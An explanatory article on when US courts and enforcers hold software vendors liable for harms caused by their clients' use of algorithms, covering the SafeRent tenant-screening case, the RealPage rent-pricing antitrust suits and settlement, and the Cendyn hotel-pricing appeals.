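# Liability of algorithm vendors for harm done by the clients who use their software

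## Who supplies the algorithm, who uses it and who can be sued

Landlords, employers, lenders and hospitals buy software that helps them set prices, rank applicants and estimate risk. The vendor is the company that builds the software and licenses it to them. The client, which AI statutes call the deployer, is the business or agency that uses it on members of the public. When a client's use of the software breaks the law or injures someone, the client is the obvious defendant, but in the United States private plaintiffs and government enforcers have also brought cases against the vendor.

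No general law of vendor liability exists, so plaintiffs have relied on other areas of law. Some have used antitrust law, as in the suits that accuse the rent-pricing company RealPage of helping landlords fix prices. Others have used agency law, as in the suit against Workday, whose software screens job applicants, or the laws on credit, consumer reports and defective products. A few legislatures have recently passed statutes that impose duties on developers. Most of the cases ended in settlement or have gone no further than a ruling on the complaint, and what each one can establish depends on the stage it reached.

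### From the model to the person harmed

In 2021 Mary Louis, a Black woman whose federal housing voucher paid about 69% of her rent, applied for an apartment in Malden, Massachusetts. The management company, Metropolitan, screened applicants with a SafeRent Solutions product. The rest of this account comes from her complaint, as summarised in Judge Angel Kelley's (2023) *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*. SafeRent's algorithm combined credit history, bankruptcy records, past-due accounts, payment performance and eviction history into a score between 200 and 800. It ignored the voucher, although the housing authority pays that money directly to the landlord. Metropolitan set the minimum score, and Louis fell below it. She offered references from a landlord and an employer, but Metropolitan replied that it took no appeals and could not override the result. She rented another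 apartment for $200 more a month.

The landlord and SafeRent both shaped that rejection. The landlord set the cut-off, but it did not know how SafeRent computed the score and could not change the algorithm. SafeRent designed the score and turned it into a recommendation to accept, decline or accept on conditions.

The supply chain is longer when the vendor builds on another company's AI. A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model, such as the large language models behind chatbots, that one company trains and many others build products on. A deployer can customise it by giving it standing written instructions, supplying documents or records for it to draw on, training it further on chosen examples (fine-tuning), or connecting it to tools such as a database or an e-mail account. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) calls anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies another company's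 model a "downstream developer", and notes that one company may fill several roles. A screening company that built its product on a rented language model would be both the model developer's customer and the landlord's vendor.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) calls the person at the end of this chain the "recipient", who bears the system's effects but had no part in producing them. It adds that nobody along the chain fully understands how the whole works. Louis lacked that understanding and, by her account, so did her landlord. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds it uncertain whether existing liability law can handle such chains, partly because outsiders have trouble tracing a harm to a particular design choice.

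### Why the injured person may prefer the vendor

A client may be a landlord who owns six apartments and has no money to pay a judgment. An applicant rejected by dozens of employers may not know which of them used the same software. If the fault is in the software's design, it recurs wherever clients use the product, so suing them one by one would take thousands of suits and leave the design unchanged. *A Home for Digital Equity*, a law review article, describes three rental applications that failed on the output of SafeRent's screening tools. Louis applied in Malden and Monica Douglas in Canton, Massachusetts, and Carmen Arroyo wanted her son to move into her apartment in Willimantic, Connecticut.

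The Markup investigated the tenant-screening industry, which has some 2,000 companies, and explained that federal law requires landlords to tell applicants which company produced a negative report, but not to hand over the report. Applicants must get the report from the company and dispute it. The company has 30 days to respond, and by then the apartment may have gone to someone else. Employers and hospitals often have no comparable reason to disclose whose software they used.

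Vendors have real arguments against liability. They have traditionally limited their exposure through warranty disclaimers and contract terms, according to an overview of vendor risk by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. They can also argue that the harm resulted from someone else's free choice. Courts take that argument seriously. Kelley's own account of the law on standing (a plaintiff's right to sue in federal court) includes the principle that a claim is weaker when the causal chain depends on what a third party does. Fortune (2024) reported that SafeRent made this argument, saying it only scored applicants and left landlords to accept or refuse them.

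### Breaking a rule, and helping someone else to break it

Direct liability is liability for breaking a rule oneself, and whether a vendor can incur it depends largely on how the legislature wrote the rule. The Fair Housing Act, the main federal law against housing discrimination, forbids making a dwelling unavailable to someone because of race or national origin, among other grounds. SafeRent argued that the Act could not apply to a company that makes no housing decisions. Kelley replied that the text prohibits acts and does not limit liability to people who make such decisions. A federal housing regulation in the eCFR supports this reading by making a person directly liable for the person's "own conduct that results in a discriminatory housing practice."

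The Massachusetts housing law is narrower, because it lists the kinds of people and businesses it covers. Kelley avoided this limit by relying on another provision, which makes it unlawful to aid or abet a violation. SafeRent therefore faced two claims on the same alleged facts, a direct one under federal law and one under state law for secondary liability, meaning liability for its part in another's breach.

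In American common law, an influential summary of judge-made law, the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, covers liability for another person's wrong in section 876. A person is liable if the two acted on a common design; if he knew that the other was breaching a duty and gave substantial assistance or encouragement; or if he gave substantial assistance and his own conduct, taken alone, also breached a duty to the victim. The Illinois Appellate Court quoted the section in a suit over a man whose friends had meant only to frighten him with their guns, and held that each participant is then liable for the entire damage, even if his share of the fault is smaller. For vendors, the knowledge requirement in the second ground is usually the obstacle, since a company that sells one product to everybody can say it did not know what a given client was doing with it.

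Under vicarious liability, an employer or principal is liable for what an employee or agent does. An agent is someone who acts on another's behalf and under that other's control, with the consent of both. Under the housing regulation, as reproduced in FindLaw's *Liability for discriminatory housing practices*, the principal is liable whether or not it knew of the conduct. Applied to software, the rule most naturally makes the client liable for what the vendor does. In the Workday case, the plaintiff needed a further argument and particular statutory wording to use agency against the vendor itself.

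### Who brings the case and what they can get

According to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website, the plaintiff in a civil case can be an individual, an organisation, a business or a government body. Private plaintiffs sue over their own injuries, while government agencies sue to enforce a statute and can often demand documents before filing. The government can also support a private plaintiff without suing. The U.S. Department of Justice did so in Louis's case, according to its page *Louis et al. v. SafeRent et al. (D. Mass.)*, by filing a "statement of interest" arguing that the Fair Housing Act applies to companies that screen residential tenants.

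A plaintiff may ask for money to make good a loss (damages) or for a court order that the defendant stop what it is doing (an injunction). Louis and her fellow plaintiffs asked for both. The difference matters more with a software vendor than with a single landlord. Damages compensate particular people for past harm, and a large vendor may be able to treat them as a cost of business, but an order to change a score can alter the treatment of everyone the vendor's clients assess from then on.

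Many of these losses are too small to justify individual lawsuits. In a class action, a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone with the same injury. Combining small potential recoveries this way can make the case financially worthwhile for a lawyer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Class Action Lawsuits* (2024).

### The stages of a case, and what each can prove

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, and the defendant's first serious chance to end it is a motion to dismiss. The judge treats the factual allegations as true, even if they seem unlikely to be proved, and decides whether together they state a plausible claim. A vendor that loses this motion has lost an argument about what the law covers, before anyone has tested the facts.

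SafeRent's history shows how a ruling on a plaintiff's allegations can differ from a ruling on the evidence. When it did business as CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, the company faced a fair housing suit in Connecticut. In 2019 the court refused to dismiss the case and held that the Fair Housing Act could reach a screening company. IAPP's overview presents that ruling as establishing that vendors come under the same rules as their landlord customers. After a trial, however, the court found on July 20, 2023 that the evidence did not show that CoreLogic had denied housing or made it unavailable. Six days later, in Massachusetts, Kelley held that SafeRent was subject to the Act on the facts that Louis alleged. The two decisions do not contradict each other. Kelley pointed out that the Connecticut court had ruled after seeing the evidence, and on a different part of the company's service.

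If the claim survives, the parties enter discovery, in which each must give the other relevant documents and let its witnesses be questioned under oath. When the plaintiff cannot see inside an algorithm, the fight over dismissal is often mainly about access to this evidence. SafeRent did not disclose its data sources or the weight it gave each factor, and Kelley declined to penalise the plaintiffs at the outset for failing to plead what only the vendor knew.

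A court that certifies a class decides that the claims belong together, not that the plaintiffs are right. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Class Action Lawsuits and Classwide Injunctive Relief* (2026), the plaintiffs must show, among other things, that the group is too large for everyone to join individually and that it shares a question central to the claims, and the judge must carry out what the Supreme Court calls a "rigorous analysis", which may overlap with the merits. Certification raises the stakes because a final judgment generally binds class members who took no part, and the prospect of paying all of them at once can push a defendant to settle even a weak claim.

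Age-discrimination and wage claims use a looser device, the collective action, which people must choose to join. Courts in California usually handle it in two steps. In the Workday case, the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes a first step that is not much more demanding than a motion to dismiss and whose only consequence is that workers who may wish to join receive notice of the suit. After discovery, the employer, or here the vendor, can ask the court to break up the group, and the judge then examines the evidence much more closely. Preliminary certification is therefore very little evidence of whether the software discriminates.

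Summary judgment is a ruling on the evidence without a trial, available when the parties have no real dispute about any fact that matters. A vendor that wins summary judgment wins the case, subject to appeal. If the court denies the vendor's request, that means only that a reasonable jury could find against the vendor. At trial, the plaintiff has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, a standard called "preponderance of the evidence" (U.S. Courts, *Civil Cases*). A trial finding is the strongest evidence a case can offer about what a vendor did, but other trial courts need not follow the legal reasoning. An appeals court's rulings bind the trial courts beneath it.

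Of the 407,379 civil cases that federal district courts closed in the year to September 2025, only 1,681, or 0.4%, reached trial, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken*. In 1990 the share was 4.3%. The parties can settle at any point, even before the plaintiff files, according to the National Women's Law Center's *Civil Litigation Process*, and a settlement ordinarily does not decide who was right.

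SafeRent settled Louis's case by agreeing to pay and to stop including its score in certain reports, such as those on applicants with housing vouchers. Shelterforce (2025), a housing magazine, reported that Louis received several thousand dollars and wrote that her lawyers "won the case". They got much of what they had asked for, but no court found that SafeRent had discriminated. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts certified the classes only for the settlement, granting an unopposed motion in its *Order Certifying the Classes for Settlement Purposes* (2024). A judge must approve a class action settlement, but the test is whether its terms are fair, reasonable and adequate.

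Companies often settle with the government through a consent decree, which a court enters as a binding order, usually without any admission by the defendant. A company that breaches the decree can be held in contempt of court, so the decree has more force than a private contract. It is weak evidence, however, and antitrust law limits its use expressly. Under 15 U.S.C. § 16(a) (text on GovInfo), a final judgment that the government wins in an antitrust case counts as initial proof for private plaintiffs who later sue the same defendant, but a consent judgment entered before any testimony does not.

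### Four questions of fact that keep coming back

Whatever the legal route, vendors and plaintiffs tend to dispute the same few facts, including who made the decision. Formally the client did, but that carries less weight when the client routinely follows the software. Metropolitan's letter told Louis that the third-party service "has denied" her tenancy, which makes it harder for the vendor to argue that it decides nothing. Some evidence suggests that such deference is common. *The Discriminatory Impacts of AI-Powered Tenant Screening Programs* cites an experiment with simulated screening reports in which landlords relied mainly on the score rather than the underlying records, even when those records showed that a court had dismissed the eviction suit or criminal charge. Landlords may read reports more carefully when they have a real unit to fill.

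A vendor's liability may also depend on whose data its software used. SafeRent supplied outside information about the applicant, and a company that assembles such information for others to use in decisions may fall under consumer-reporting law. A vendor whose program only sorts the client's own files seems more like a supplier of office equipment. In price-fixing cases, the question about data is whether the vendor used one competitor's confidential figures to advise another.

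A vendor's knowledge or intent can decide the outcome even when every other fact is the same. Louis's discrimination claims relied on disparate impact, which concerns a rule's unequal effect on a protected group and requires no proof of intent. Those claims survived the motion to dismiss. Her side also claimed that selling the score was an unfair business practice under Massachusetts consumer law, which generally requires egregious conduct. Kelley dismissed that claim because nothing in the complaint suggested that SafeRent's conduct was egregious.

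A vendor's liability also depends on how much of the software the client can configure. Metropolitan could set only the cut-off, which helped the case against SafeRent. Vendors have a better defence where clients change more. IAPP's overview notes that a vendor is less likely to be liable for a defective design if the client substantially modified the software or if the defect came from the client's own specifications. But leaving the settings to the client does not always protect the vendor. The Connecticut court reasoned in 2019 that a screening company should not escape liability by letting customers set unlawful standards. Responsibility is hardest to assign with foundation models. Vendor and client can usually both foresee the harms of a tool built for one task from the start, whereas *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that the work of a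 general-purpose model's developer is much further removed from the eventual injury, with more companies, each more specialised, in between.

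## The vendor as a party to price-fixing: RealPage

The plaintiffs in the SafeRent case had to argue that a housing law applied to a company that doesn't provide housing. The renters and governments that sued RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents, could make a more direct accusation. Price-fixing requires an agreement, and everyone who joins the agreement commits the offence. RealPage had a contract with every landlord who used its software, and the dispute is over whether those contracts amounted to an agreement to fix prices.

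### Why an agreement is needed

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust statute of 1890, forbids every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. A landlord who raises rents alone does not violate it, however steep the rise, and neither do two landlords who watch each other's advertised prices and separately decide to follow. The plaintiff has to prove that the landlords agreed. The agreement can be unspoken, and courts often infer it from conduct that would make little sense for a company acting alone.

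The court then asks what kind of agreement it was. A plain agreement between competitors to fix prices is illegal per se, so judges condemn it without hearing any defence that the prices were reasonable. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which requires the plaintiff to show harm to competition in a particular market, usually by showing that the defendants had the power to raise prices there. The defendants may answer that the arrangement had benefits. Rule-of-reason cases are slower, more expensive and much harder for plaintiffs to win.

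Competitors can also coordinate through a company that does not compete with them. Lawyers describe this as a wheel, in which the common partner is the hub, its dealings with each competitor are the spokes, and an understanding among the competitors is the rim. The classic Supreme Court case is *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). The manager of a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, naming all eight as addressees on each letter. He demanded, among other things, that they make rival cinemas charge a minimum ticket price. Although nobody proved that the distributors had spoken to one another, the Court upheld a finding that they had agreed, because each knew that the others had received the same demand and that the plan would work only if all of them took part.

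The hub of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy can be as liable as the competitors it connects if those competitors also agreed with one another (the "rim"). Courts are more lenient when there are only separate contracts between the hub and each competitor. In 2015 a federal appeals court in New York upheld a price-fixing judgment against Apple for organising five publishers to raise the price of e-books, although Apple was their retailer and not a rival publisher.

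A landlord who licenses RealPage's software knows that other landlords license it too. In December 2023, Judge Waverly Crenshaw, who was hearing the renters' class actions in Tennessee, had to decide whether that was enough to plead an agreement among the landlords. Assuming the renters' allegations were true, he refused to dismiss the main complaint. He thought the strongest evidence of an agreement was the allegation that each landlord gave RealPage its confidential data knowing that RealPage would require the same of its competitors and use all of it to recommend rents. But he declined to apply the per se rule, partly because landlords could reject the recommendations, and said he would apply the rule of reason instead.

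### From the landlord's records to a recommended rent

The Justice Department gave the fullest account of how the software worked in its lawsuit against RealPage, filed on August 23, 2024, with several states as co-plaintiffs. It added six property managers as defendants on January 7, 2025. RealPage has not admitted this account, and no court has made findings on it.

RealPage licenses three pricing products for ordinary apartment buildings: AI Revenue Management (AIRM), YieldStar and Lease Rent Options (LRO). According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), a filing that explains a proposed antitrust settlement to the court and the public, AIRM and YieldStar run on landlords' confidential records, including rental applications, new leases, renewal offers and acceptances, and occupancy projections. The software pulls these records from the programs landlords use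 to track payments and leases, such as RealPage's own OneSite. LRO uses only what a landlord types in, though that has sometimes included competitors' confidential figures.

Landlords agree to share the records as part of the licence, and RealPage updates them nightly, according to the American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that argues for strong antitrust enforcement. The records include what tenants pay after discounts and how many people have visited or applied, which rivals can't learn from advertisements. RealPage also gathered figures through market surveys by telephone and e-mail.

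RealPage used the pooled records to train the three models behind AIRM. One, AI Demand, predicts how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for a unit at a given property. The other two predict how likely a tenant is to renew an expiring lease, one before the landlord has approved a renewal rent and the other after. Because the records were pooled, data on one landlord's tenants improved the forecasts that other landlords received.

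The software applied the models to a particular building and estimated its supply and demand. It calculated how many leases the landlord needed to sign to reach its target occupancy, and it compared each floor plan with competitors' rents to determine its position in the market. It then recommended a rent for the floor plan and calculated prices for individual units. Willow Bridge, a defendant that manages more than 240,000 apartments, reviewed the recommendations daily, according to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on the company's settlement.

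Some rules overrode the ordinary calculation, and the department alleged that these "guardrails" tended to push rents up. The software used competitors' data to set a floor and a ceiling for each price. It would not recommend a rent below the floor, but it could recommend one above the ceiling. Another rule raised the recommended rent when a floor plan reached its target occupancy. The complaint, published through GovInfo, also alleges that AIRM and YieldStar discouraged discounts and negotiation, and used competitors' data to manage when leases expired.

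Landlords could refuse a recommendation, but according to the American Antitrust Institute's summary of the complaint, RealPage made refusing difficult and time-consuming and encouraged clients to turn on a feature that accepted recommendations automatically. RealPage also employed pricing advisers who consulted with clients on their settings and rents. It held user meetings where, the department alleged, competing landlords used confidential data to discuss pricing strategies and market trends.

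### RealPage's own part in the violation

The department brought two claims under Section 1, both alleging agreements to which RealPage was a party. The first alleged an agreement to share and use competitively sensitive information. The second alleged an agreement to use the software as RealPage had designed it, which aligned the way competing landlords set rents. For the second claim, the department relied on RealPage's individual contracts with landlords, which it said collectively harmed competition, rather than describing a pact that the landlords had negotiated with one another. It also alleged that both RealPage and the landlords knew what the software was for, and that they used the phrase "a rising tide rises all ships" to explain that the products would move prices in step with the market.

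This theory avoids much of the difficulty of proving aiding and abetting. The government did not have to show that a landlord had broken the law and that RealPage had knowingly helped, because RealPage's own contracts were the alleged violation. The theory also weakens the usual defence that the client makes the final decision. A landlord's freedom to reject a price affects how much harm the agreement did, and perhaps what kind of agreement it was, but not whether RealPage made one.

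The department brought its remaining claim against RealPage alone, under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which forbids a company to monopolise a market even if it has no agreement with others. The department alleged that RealPage had collected so much confidential data through its licences that other sellers of pricing software could not compete unless they made similar deals with landlords.

Under the rule of reason, these claims would have depended on market power. According to WSOC-TV, a Charlotte station, North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of the one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas. RealPage answered that its use of data had historically pushed rents lower, according to The Real Deal (2025), a property-industry publication. The federal government and RealPage settled their case, so no trial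 tested either side's figures in it.

### What the settlement requires

The parties filed the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) on November 24. It has separate rules for "runtime operation", when the software produces a price for a particular building, and "model training", when RealPage adjusts a model on past data. A rival's figures used at run time can directly affect today's rent, while training data affect it only through the general patterns a model has learned.

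At run time, RealPage may not use other owners' nonpublic data unless a building has less than two years of its own records and its owner has no comparable property. RealPage may then use data from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area, but it may not use the same data for competing owners in one area. It may also keep making limited use of survey data it collected up to September 30, 2024, but it may not run new surveys for its pricing products.

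RealPage may train its models on other owners' nonpublic data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from a lease still in force. The department chose these conditions because 12 months is the most common lease length and only about 7% of leases run longer. So that RealPage does not have to check every lease, the judgment treats records in a database copy at least 16 months old as inactive. RealPage may not train on other owners' rents, even old ones, except for the model that predicts renewals after a rent offer, because that model cannot work without them.

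The judgment also limits the geographic detail of RealPage's models. The three existing models may distinguish between states but not between smaller areas, and any later model that RealPage trains on such data may not distinguish between places within the country at all. The department reasoned that states tend to be larger than the largest local market in its complaint, so a statewide pattern would be of little use for coordinating rents in one city. That reasoning is weaker for a state such as Rhode Island, which lies entirely within one metropolitan area.

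Several rules address the features that, by the department's account, tilted prices upward:

- Clients must set their own limits for automatic acceptance, and RealPage may not pay or otherwise reward them for accepting a recommendation or obstruct them when they reject one.
- Clients must be able to let recommendations fall below the price floor by as much as they rise above the ceiling, and any cap on daily changes must apply equally in both directions.
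- The rule that raises rents in a nearly full building may use only that building's own information, and RealPage may not lower the number of leases the software aims for, apart from rounding.

RealPage's pricing advisers may not disclose one owner's confidential data while advising another, and they must swear every year that they have not. At user meetings, RealPage may not discuss pricing strategies, or market trends based on nonpublic data, or help others discuss them. Its antitrust compliance officer must attend these meetings, or send someone trained in antitrust law, and report any breach.

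The department selects a monitor, whom RealPage pays. The monitor serves for three years, and the department can extend the term by up to 18 months. The monitor may interview staff, inspect the source code and obtain documents on how RealPage trains its models. The judgment lasts seven years, though the department can end it after four. The department need only prove a breach of the terms to the ordinary civil standard. It may also reopen the case within five years if the remedy has failed.

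RealPage must also help the department against the remaining landlords by supplying documents and testimony and making up to 25 employees available for as many as 100 hours of interviews. This duty applies only if RealPage settles with all the states that were co-plaintiffs when the court entered an initial order in the case. At least some of those states are still litigating against RealPage.

### Objections and court approval

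Federal law requires the department to publish an antitrust settlement and invite comments before a judge decides whether it is in the public interest. The judge's review is narrow. The department told the court, quoting an appeals court, that the judge need only confirm that the settlement falls "within the reaches of the public interest". Approval is therefore little evidence of whether RealPage broke the law or whether these are the best available terms.

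The American Antitrust Institute objected that the main data rule, which bars the use of other owners' data at run time, does not cover what landlords type in about their competitors. In a city with a handful of large landlords, one of them could collect its rivals' leasing projections and have the software use them to set its rents. The institute was wrong to say that RealPage could train models on such entries, because the judgment forbids it. RealPage also may not pass one landlord's entries to another. Still, the software may use the entries at run time, which is hard to reconcile with the department's assurance that a price will rest only on the owner's own data and public information.

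The institute also found the wording of the run-time ban ambiguous. The ban covers data from properties whose owners differ from the owner of a "Subject Property", which the judgment defines as a property for which the software provides prices. If "Subject Property" means one building at a time, RealPage cannot use any other landlord's data to price that building. If it means every building on the software, RealPage could keep pooling all its clients' data and would lose only the data of landlords who do not license the software. The institute thought that other passages favoured the first, stricter reading, and the department plainly assumed that reading in its explanation to the court. Under a further clause, the court must read the judgment in light of its purpose of restoring competition, which makes the second reading risky for RealPage.

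A harder objection is that the software's rules could raise rents even without anyone's confidential data. The institute gave the example of RealPage recommending an arbitrary 20% rise to every client in a city. Each client could safely raise rents by 10%, knowing that its competitors had probably received similar advice. Lee Hepner, an antitrust lawyer quoted by Common Dreams, said, "Fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing!" The judgment partly addresses this objection, because landlords now control some of the limits on price changes and RealPage can no longer press them to accept its recommendations. But it does not directly forbid RealPage to give competing landlords recommendations from one common formula. The litigation over the hotel-pricing vendor Cendyn concerns whether a common formula can be unlawful when clients share no confidential data.

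The Justice Department told the court in its *Response to Public Comments* (2026) that it had considered eight comments and still supported the settlement. According to Perlman's *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (2026), the department maintained that the deal fully resolved the concerns about rents. The federal court in North Carolina approved the settlement in mid-May 2026, as the legal news service MLex reported on May 18 in *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). That headline is misleading about the states, because WSOC-TV confirmed with the North Carolina attorney general's office that the state's case was continuing.

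Under the decree, RealPage pays no damages to the federal government and admits nothing. The parties consented to it "without trial or adjudication of any issue of fact or law". The Real Deal reported that Stephen Weissman, one of RealPage's lawyers, said the decree would "bless" the legality of the company's products. It does give RealPage a set of rules that the department accepts, but it does not bind the states or private plaintiffs, and the court did not rule that the software is lawful.

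RealPage's competitors may end up following the same rules as RealPage. The Justice Department (2025) explained in January of that year that Cortland, the first landlord to settle with it, had to stop using RealPage's software. The department had softened its position by July 2026. Its *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge lets that landlord use any pricing product that complies with the RealPage judgment. A vendor other than RealPage must certify that its product meets either those terms or the stricter ones written for Willow Bridge. Vendors that the government never sued therefore have a commercial reason to adopt the terms.

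### The renters' money and the states' cases

Renters filed their own suits in late 2022 and early 2023, against RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators. The federal courts gathered these cases in Tennessee. Antitrust law lets a private plaintiff recover three times the loss, plus legal fees, which gives defendants a strong reason to settle. Greystar, the country's largest landlord, agreed to pay $50 million, according to Fortune (2025). In October 2025, The Real Deal reported that 27 landlords and managers were settling for an estimated $141 million in total.

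The total later passed $359 million, when the renters asked for final approval of settlements with "multiple landlords" (Law360, *Renters Seek Final OK For $360M RealPage Antitrust Deals*). The court found the settlements fair and adequate in a filing of October 15, 2026 (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

The outcome for RealPage itself is less clear. Strupp describes the lawsuit over its software as settled, but the order she quotes dismisses the action only "as to the Settling Defendants", and Law360 describes the paying defendants as landlords. The order therefore ends the renters' claims against RealPage only if RealPage is also a settling defendant. At some point, the renters' lawyers were negotiating a deal, and several state attorneys general wanted a say in it. According to Law360's *Judge Rejects Updated AG Bid To Join RealPage Deal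 Talks*, the Tennessee judge kept the states out of the talks but agreed to consider their objections to any terms.

Ten states had joined the Justice Department's suit, and none of them was part of the department's settlement with RealPage. They have settled with some of the landlords. Greystar agreed to pay nine of the states $7 million. It also settled with the federal government, without paying it damages, and the court entered that judgment on March 2, 2026. In June 2026 the court entered a $7 million settlement between nine states and LivCor, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026).

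RealPage has argued that the federal settlement leaves the states nothing to sue for. The states have asked the North Carolina court to reject that argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. If the court agrees with RealPage, a decree without damages or an admission of wrongdoing could end claims the states never agreed to give up. Otherwise, the states can continue to seek a ruling on whether the contracts were unlawful.

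Several other governments sued separately. Kentucky has settled with Greystar in its own federal case, according to Law360's *Greystar Settles Out Of Kentucky's RealPage Antitrust Case*. The District of Columbia sued RealPage and a group of landlords in its local court, and has settled with two more of the landlords for $9.3 million, according to Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*. The judge has cancelled the March 29, 2027 jury trial date in the District's case against RealPage, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

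## Where shared pricing software did not create liability, and where it may: Cendyn, Yardi and state laws

The Justice Department argued that RealPage's separate contracts with landlords, taken together, harmed competition. RealPage settled, so no court ruled on that argument. By then, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, had rejected a similar argument about Cendyn, whose software recommends hotel room rates. It held in August 2025 that Cendyn's licences with Las Vegas hotels did not restrain competition between those hotels. In July 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, allowed a suit over the use of the same software in Atlantic City to go ahead. Both courts ruled only on the complaints.

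### Las Vegas: the licences alone

The plaintiffs in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, a Ninth Circuit case, had rented hotel rooms on the Las Vegas Strip. Cendyn's main product, GuestRev, continuously receives a hotel's own prices and occupancy figures and recommends room prices at least once a day. A companion tool collects competitors' public prices. If a hotel puts GuestRev on "autopilot", the recommended prices go straight into the booking system, and only staff with special permission can override them. According to the guests, Cendyn advertised that clients accept 90% of its recommendations.

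The guests alleged that the hotels had agreed among themselves to license the software and follow its recommendations, which would have been a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. They also alleged that the separate licences had together raised prices. The trial court dismissed both claims, and the guests appealed only the second. Judge Carlos Bea, who wrote the appeal opinion, therefore had to assume that each hotel had chosen the software independently.

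On that assumption, Bea asked whether a licence restrained competition in renting rooms on the Strip. The licence required the hotel to pay and Cendyn to supply the software, but it did not dictate the hotel's rates or stop the hotel from buying a rival program. Both sides had called the licences "vertical" agreements, meaning ones between companies at different levels of a supply chain, such as a manufacturer and a retailer. Bea disagreed, comparing Cendyn to a tax adviser, who can affect a hotel's profits without taking part in producing hotel rooms.

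Bea also thought that the licences left the hotels with the same incentive to compete. If several hotels hire one market-research firm and learn that their guests like to sleep late, they may all start to sell late check-outs, but each still gains by undercutting the others. Higher prices after the hotels adopted the software proved little, because prices can also rise in a competitive market. He saw no legal basis for judging the licences as a group, since none of them harmed competition individually.

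The market-research example is easier than the case Bea had to decide, because the research firm leaves each hotel to work out what to charge, whereas Cendyn recommends prices to several competitors at once. A hotel's incentive to undercut its rivals depends on what it can predict about their prices, and it can predict more if it knows they mostly follow the same software.

Bea limited the ruling in his footnotes. He wrote that the analysis "might change" if the guests had alleged that Cendyn shared the hotels' confidential information among its licensees. He left open whether a company restrains trade when it gives a third party binding control over its prices. He also noted that hotels that all agreed to follow optional recommendations would still be fixing prices. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on April 20, 2026.

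### Atlantic City: pooled data and friction on overrides

In the Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), guests sued Cendyn and the operators of six casino-hotels, and they kept the hub-and-spoke claim. They alleged that the software combines each hotel's current, non-public prices and occupancy figures with its competitors' and uses the combined data to recommend a rate to each hotel. They also alleged that every hotel knew this and knew that the others knew it too.

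The trial judge had dismissed the complaint in 2024 as substantially similar to the one in Nevada. She noted that the hotels had signed up over 14 years and kept the final say over prices, and that the guests had not adequately alleged that Cendyn pooled the data. The Third Circuit disagreed on each point.

The guests had no direct evidence of an agreement, so Judge Theodore McKee, writing for the court, looked for indirect evidence. Plaintiffs must show both parallel conduct, meaning that competitors behaved alike, and "plus factors", such as a motive to conspire or conduct against a hotel's own interests.

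As evidence of parallel conduct, the guests alleged that all the hotels were using the software by mid-2018 and that prices then rose while occupancy fell. They said occupancy dropped by 8% between 2017 and 2019 while room revenue grew by about 22%. In 2022 the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. Consumer prices rose by about 14% from 2019 to 2022, so inflation may explain much of the hotels' price increase. Hard Rock, which opened in 2018, did not fit the pattern.

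McKee gave most weight to the economics of casinos. An empty room costs a casino-hotel the room rate and whatever the guest would have lost at the tables, so a hotel with falling occupancy should cut its rates. These hotels did not, and the court could "think of no other explanation" than collusion. That conclusion is too strong, because a company may simply be maximising its profit, as Bea observed in the Las Vegas case about a similar shift from filling rooms to charging more for them.

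The hotels' freedom to reject a price did not defeat the claim either. The guests alleged that hotels accepted 90% of the recommendations, that Cendyn told them to override prices only in "need and extreme circumstances", and that it scored them on how often they overrode. McKee added that an agreement on prices is unlawful even if the parties sometimes depart from it. The different sign-up dates mattered less than the trial judge had thought, because the guests did not claim that the conspiracy began with the licences. Hotels could have licensed the software independently and started to collude through it years later.

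The court did not require the guests to explain how the algorithm combined the data, because they did not have Cendyn's code. It also said it was drawing no conclusions about how the software works. The International Center for Law & Economics, which filed a brief supporting the defendants, had asked whether petrol stations that use the same pricing formulas in Excel would be breaking the law. McKee answered that people who use the same spreadsheet separately do not pool their confidential figures. He borrowed a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission: if a man named Bob isn't allowed to collect competitors' confidential pricing plans and tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably isn't either.

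In a footnote important for the vendor, the court wrote that it does not matter whether Cendyn's software is a "hub", a "conduit" or something else, as long as the guests plausibly allege that it helps competitors carry out an agreement.

### Whether the two appeals conflict

Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Willkie, see a possible conflict between the rulings. In *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, they noted that the claims were analogous and the vendor was the same, and suggested that the Supreme Court might now take up the question. The Court declined to hear the Las Vegas case three months before the Third Circuit ruled, so its refusal does not show whether it sees a conflict.

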